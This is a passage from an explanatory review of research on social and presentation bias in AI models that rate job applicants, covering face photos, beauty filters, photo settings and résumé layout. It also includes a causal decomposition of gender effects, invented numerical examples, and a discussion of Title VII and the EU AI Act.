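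Asking the model for its reasons would not have revealed the influence of the face. In a version of the task where the model gave short explanations, 57% of its explanations about salary referred to context. The context was the same in all ten versions of a photograph, so it can't explain why the model's answers differed between them.

### Race in words and race in a face

The way a test conveys race can also change how much social bias it measures. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, Kamruzzaman and Kim asked four open models how a particular person would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a text. Some prompts described the person in words, such as "a Black woman", while others contained a photograph of a face and did not mention race or gender.

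Race gaps were generally larger with words than with photographs, though photographs did not remove them. With words, for example, Gemma 3 12B was much more likely to answer "very offensive" when the prompt named a Black person. One gender gap reversed direction, with Gemma answering "barely polite" more often for men when given words but more often for women when given photographs.

The models could usually identify the people in the photographs as Asian, Black or White (76% to 100% of the time), so failure to recognise race is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a written label, race and gender are the only known facts about the person. A photograph also shows age, hair and other individual features, so the two versions differ in content as well as presentation. The models were also predicting other people's reactions rather than judging applicants. Still, the result is a good reason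 not to assume that a hiring system tested with written labels will behave the same way with photographs.

### When the setting and the group interact

Social bias and presentation bias may interact rather than simply add up. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, tested this more directly by varying both the setting and the applicant's group. They gave eight VLMs a job description and a résumé, with or without a generated picture of the applicant. The pictures showed Black, White and Asian men and women, and each person's facial identity stayed the same across 25 settings, such as an office, a park and a kitchen. The models rated each applicant on ten questions, and the researchers added up the ratings.

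An office picture raised GPT-4o's total by 1.9 points over the résumé alone, while a cooking picture lowered it by 0.2. Every picture raised LLaVA-OneVision-72B's total, by between 3.5 points (snowboarding) and 5.7 points (a portrait on a rooftop). Any picture therefore added at least 3.5 points, and the choice of setting accounts for at most 2.2. InternVL2.5-26B's ratings were 0.6 to 0.8 points lower with a picture, whatever the setting.

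Kim and colleagues compared scores by race and gender for three smaller models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B rated men above women, by 0.13 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 among White applicants. White men's advantage was largest in pictures of indoor hobbies such as cooking and reading, so the setting affected the size of the social bias. A Qwen model instead gave Black applicants the highest scores. The pictures of each group necessarily showed different people, so some of these gaps may come from individual faces rather than from race or gender.

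An invented example shows why such interactions matter. Suppose a model gives equally qualified applicants from groups A and B these scores:

| | Plain photo | Polished photo | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Group B | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Gap between groups | 2 | 6 | |

A test with only plain photos would find a social bias of 2 points, and a test with only polished photos would find 6. Testing the effect of polish only on group A would overstate how much it helps group B. Only a test of all four combinations of group and photo style would show that polish helps group A twice as much as group B.

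### Does attractiveness belong to the person?

Beauty filters make presentation bias harder to tell from social bias. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on photographs of 462 people with and without such a filter. People had rated 96% of the faces as more attractive with it. Clothes, expressions and backgrounds were the same throughout. The models answered 91 two-option questions about each picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse.

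Averaged across the models' results in the paper, the filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions (the abstract gives 86.2%). On questions that contrasted a good trait with a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and nearly all the significant changes favoured the filtered face. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect.

Whether a preference for attractive faces is presentation bias depends on where the attractiveness comes from. A filter changes the photograph but not the applicant's abilities, so for a hiring decision it is presentation. An unfiltered face is part of the person and is harder to change than a background. A model that prefers attractive faces would favor both, so the same preference can cause presentation bias between two photographs of one applicant and an unfair difference between two applicants.

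The filter also affected differences between social groups. Gender differences were stronger with filtered faces in five of the seven models, while race differences were weaker in three. Gulati and colleagues therefore argue for testing attractiveness together with gender, age and race. A filter may also change a face's apparent age or skin tone, and so alter signs of group membership as well as attractiveness.

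### Qualifications, proxies and a direct path

Face-only edits can show whether an applicant's group affects their score when everything else is equal. In real applications, groups often differ in education and work experience. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic résumés that preserve these differences. They drew education, experience, names and home states from US population data for five occupations: nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models and four VLMs scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

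In the study's causal graph, gender can affect the score through qualifications (education and years of experience), through proxies (name and home state), and directly. Race and age can affect all of these variables, so the analysis adjusts for them.

If Y is the score and W stands for qualifications and proxies together, the total and direct effects are

total effect = E[Y(male)] − E[Y(female)]

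direct effect = E[Y(male, W as for women)] − E[Y(female)]

Here E is the average score if every applicant had the stated gender. The rest of the total effect passes through qualifications or proxies. To measure the part that passes through qualifications, the researchers change the qualifications while the proxies stay as they would be for women, then again while they stay as they would be for men, and average the two results. They do the same for proxies. The three parts then sum to the total:

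total = direct + through qualifications + through proxies

The table shows four results in points, with positive numbers favouring men.

| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction, no photo | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
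| InternVL2-8B, construction, with photo | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

For software developers, GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same average score. Men's advantage of 1.63 points through qualifications was offset by women's advantage of 1.66 points through the other two routes, so comparing only the average scores would have missed both.

The direct effects need more caution. Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect in 49 of 80 cases without a photo and conclude that the models inferred gender or race from other details and used it. But the name is already counted in the proxy route, and nothing else in these résumés depends on gender once qualifications, state, race and age are fixed, so the true direct effect of gender should be zero.

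The estimates probably arise because the analysis sorts first names into broad categories and has few men with typically female names to compare, so it may divide the influence of names between the two routes unreliably. For Gemini's accountants, the sum of the two estimates, −0.96, is probably more reliable than either +5.25 or −6.21 alone.

A photo creates a direct route for gender to affect the score, because it shows gender and is not among the proxies. Adding one noticeably strengthened the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Apart from InternVL2's 7-point change for construction labourers, no total effect of gender changed by more than about 1.1 points. In all five occupations, adding photos slightly raised GPT-4o's scores for non-White applicants relative to White ones, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The image generator also varied details such as hair and glasses, so these changes may be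 partly due to features other than race or gender.

### Adding layout and photo quality

*PopResume* uses one fixed template, so it can't measure the effect of a résumé's design. Although the study doesn't do this, its graph could include a variable for presentation (the résumé's layout and the photo's quality), with an arrow to the score. If one group has better access to good photographers or templates, the graph would also need an arrow from group to presentation.

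Suppose a model scores applicants like this:

score = 50 + 3 × (years of experience) + 6 (if the application looks polished) + 2 (if the name is typical of group A)

Group A has six years of experience on average, and 70% of its applications look polished. Group B has five years and 40%. Everyone in group A has a typical group A name, and nobody in group B does. The average scores are 74.2 and 67.4, and the gap of 6.8 points has three sources:

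| Route | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 3 × (6 − 5) | 3.0 |
| Presentation | 6 × (0.7 − 0.4) | 1.8 |
| Name | 2 × (1 − 0) | 2.0 |

The polish bonus is presentation bias, because applicants from any group gain 6 points from it. The name bonus is social bias. Removing names would leave a gap of 4.8 points, and putting every application into the same plain format would leave 5.0. An analysis that left out presentation would attribute the 1.8 points it contributes to another route. If people with more experience also had better templates, some of those points would appear under qualifications and look legitimate.

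A model can therefore harm a group without responding to any sign of that group. Suppose all applicants are equally qualified, names have no effect, and only polished applications score high enough for an interview. If 70% of applications from group A are polished and 40% from group B are, group B's interview rate is 57% of group A's. That is well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rough warning level for discrimination. We can only infer that groups differ in this way, since none of these studies measures who has access to good photographs or templates.

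### Legal duties

Yu and colleagues explain that, under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the disparity comes from job-related criteria and business necessity. It would probably be easier to defend considering a résumé's layout when hiring a graphic designer than when hiring a nurse.

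The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures against them. Article 15 requires the systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

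Neither article mentions résumé templates or photo quality. If the same applicant gets a different score in a different template, that is arguably a robustness problem under Article 15. If the higher-scoring template is also less available to a protected group, it may be a discrimination problem too. Testing the system on a single template would not reveal either problem.
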